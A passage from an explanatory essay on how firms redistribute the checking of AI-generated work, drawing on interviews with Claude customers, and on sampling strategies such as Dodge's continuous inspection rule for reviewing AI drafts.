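Employers can also change who does the checking. *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews that Anthropic conducted at 58 companies, all of them Claude customers. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose a varied set of companies, not a representative one. The interviews can therefore show what firms have tried, but not how common or successful it is.

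AI can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers used to learn on, which left law firms with a training problem. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, firms responded by having junior and senior lawyers review the AI's first draft together. This addresses the risk that beginners never learn the skill, because the senior lawyer can explain why a clause that reads well is wrong. Joint review is expensive because it takes up two people's time, and senior lawyers are the firm's most costly staff. Juniors would probably learn more if they wrote down their own objections first.

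Elsewhere, the work of checking AI output had shifted to colleagues without anyone deciding that it should. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written texts that heavy users sent to their colleagues. One IT team received seven pages of AI-generated instructions. The sender may spend seconds on such a message, while the recipient spends ten minutes or more working out what it means. At one company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. A mistake that reaches someone that senior has usually passed several people who could have caught it with less effort.

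A firm could deal with this by making whoever sends AI-written work responsible for checking it. Responsibility has to cover later upkeep too. Staff with no programming experience were building their own software with Claude. One of them, a quality inspector at a chemical plant, made a program to monitor filtration. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way but decided against it after working out the costs.

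The person responsible also needs time to check. 虎嗅网 reports that, among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave them more rest. Some employees hid the time they saved. Some managers used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask people in real time why they had slowed down. Someone who seems slow may be checking carefully, so this kind of monitoring could easily discourage careful checks.

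Anthropic's own hiring has changed in a similar direction. Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise, and that junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring. But people usually need to be able to do the work to judge it well, so a company that hires for judgement alone may overestimate how much judgement its new hires have.

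### Checking a sample or checking everything

Once agents write more than people have time to read, nobody can check everything carefully. The choice is then between a quick look at all of it and a careful look at some. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 drafts contain a serious error:

| How the analyst checks | Time | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 carefully, 15 minutes each, catching 80% | 25 hours | 4 |
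| All 100 quickly, 3 minutes each, catching 20% | 5 hours | 1 |
| A random 20 carefully | 5 hours | 0.8 |
| The 20 riskiest carefully, if they contain 3 of the errors | 5 hours | 2.4 |

The first row holds only if she reads the hundredth draft as closely as the first, which is optimistic. Choosing by risk is clearly the best of the five-hour options, provided she can tell which drafts are risky. The Swedish mammography trial similarly reserved the second radiologist for the scans with the highest AI scores, although at least one radiologist still looked at every scan.

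A random sample catches the fewest errors, but she can use it to estimate how often the AI is wrong. The riskiest drafts aren't typical enough for that. She should pick at least a few drafts at random, or she won't notice if the AI starts to make mistakes in reports that look routine. A precise estimate takes many drafts. If she checks 20 random drafts perfectly and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. After 60 drafts with no errors, that limit falls to about 5%.

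Factories have had the same problem for much longer. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a rule for inspecting goods on a production line. The inspector checks every item until a certain number in a row are sound, then checks only a random fraction, and returns to checking everything after finding a defect. The analyst could check every draft until 30 in a row are sound, and then one in five, which would reduce a 15-minute check to an average of 3 minutes per report. She would go back to checking every draft after any serious error and whenever the supplier updates the AI. If the AI made errors in 10% of drafts and she caught 80% of those she checked, the chance of 30 in a row looking sound would be only 8%.

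Sampling works best when errors share a cause. If she finds that the AI has used June's file for one client, she can look for the same mistake in the other reports before they go out. When errors are unrelated, finding one in the sample doesn't help her find others in the drafts she didn't open. She should still check every recommendation to close a shop, because the harm from one wrong closure would far outweigh the time saved by skipping the check.
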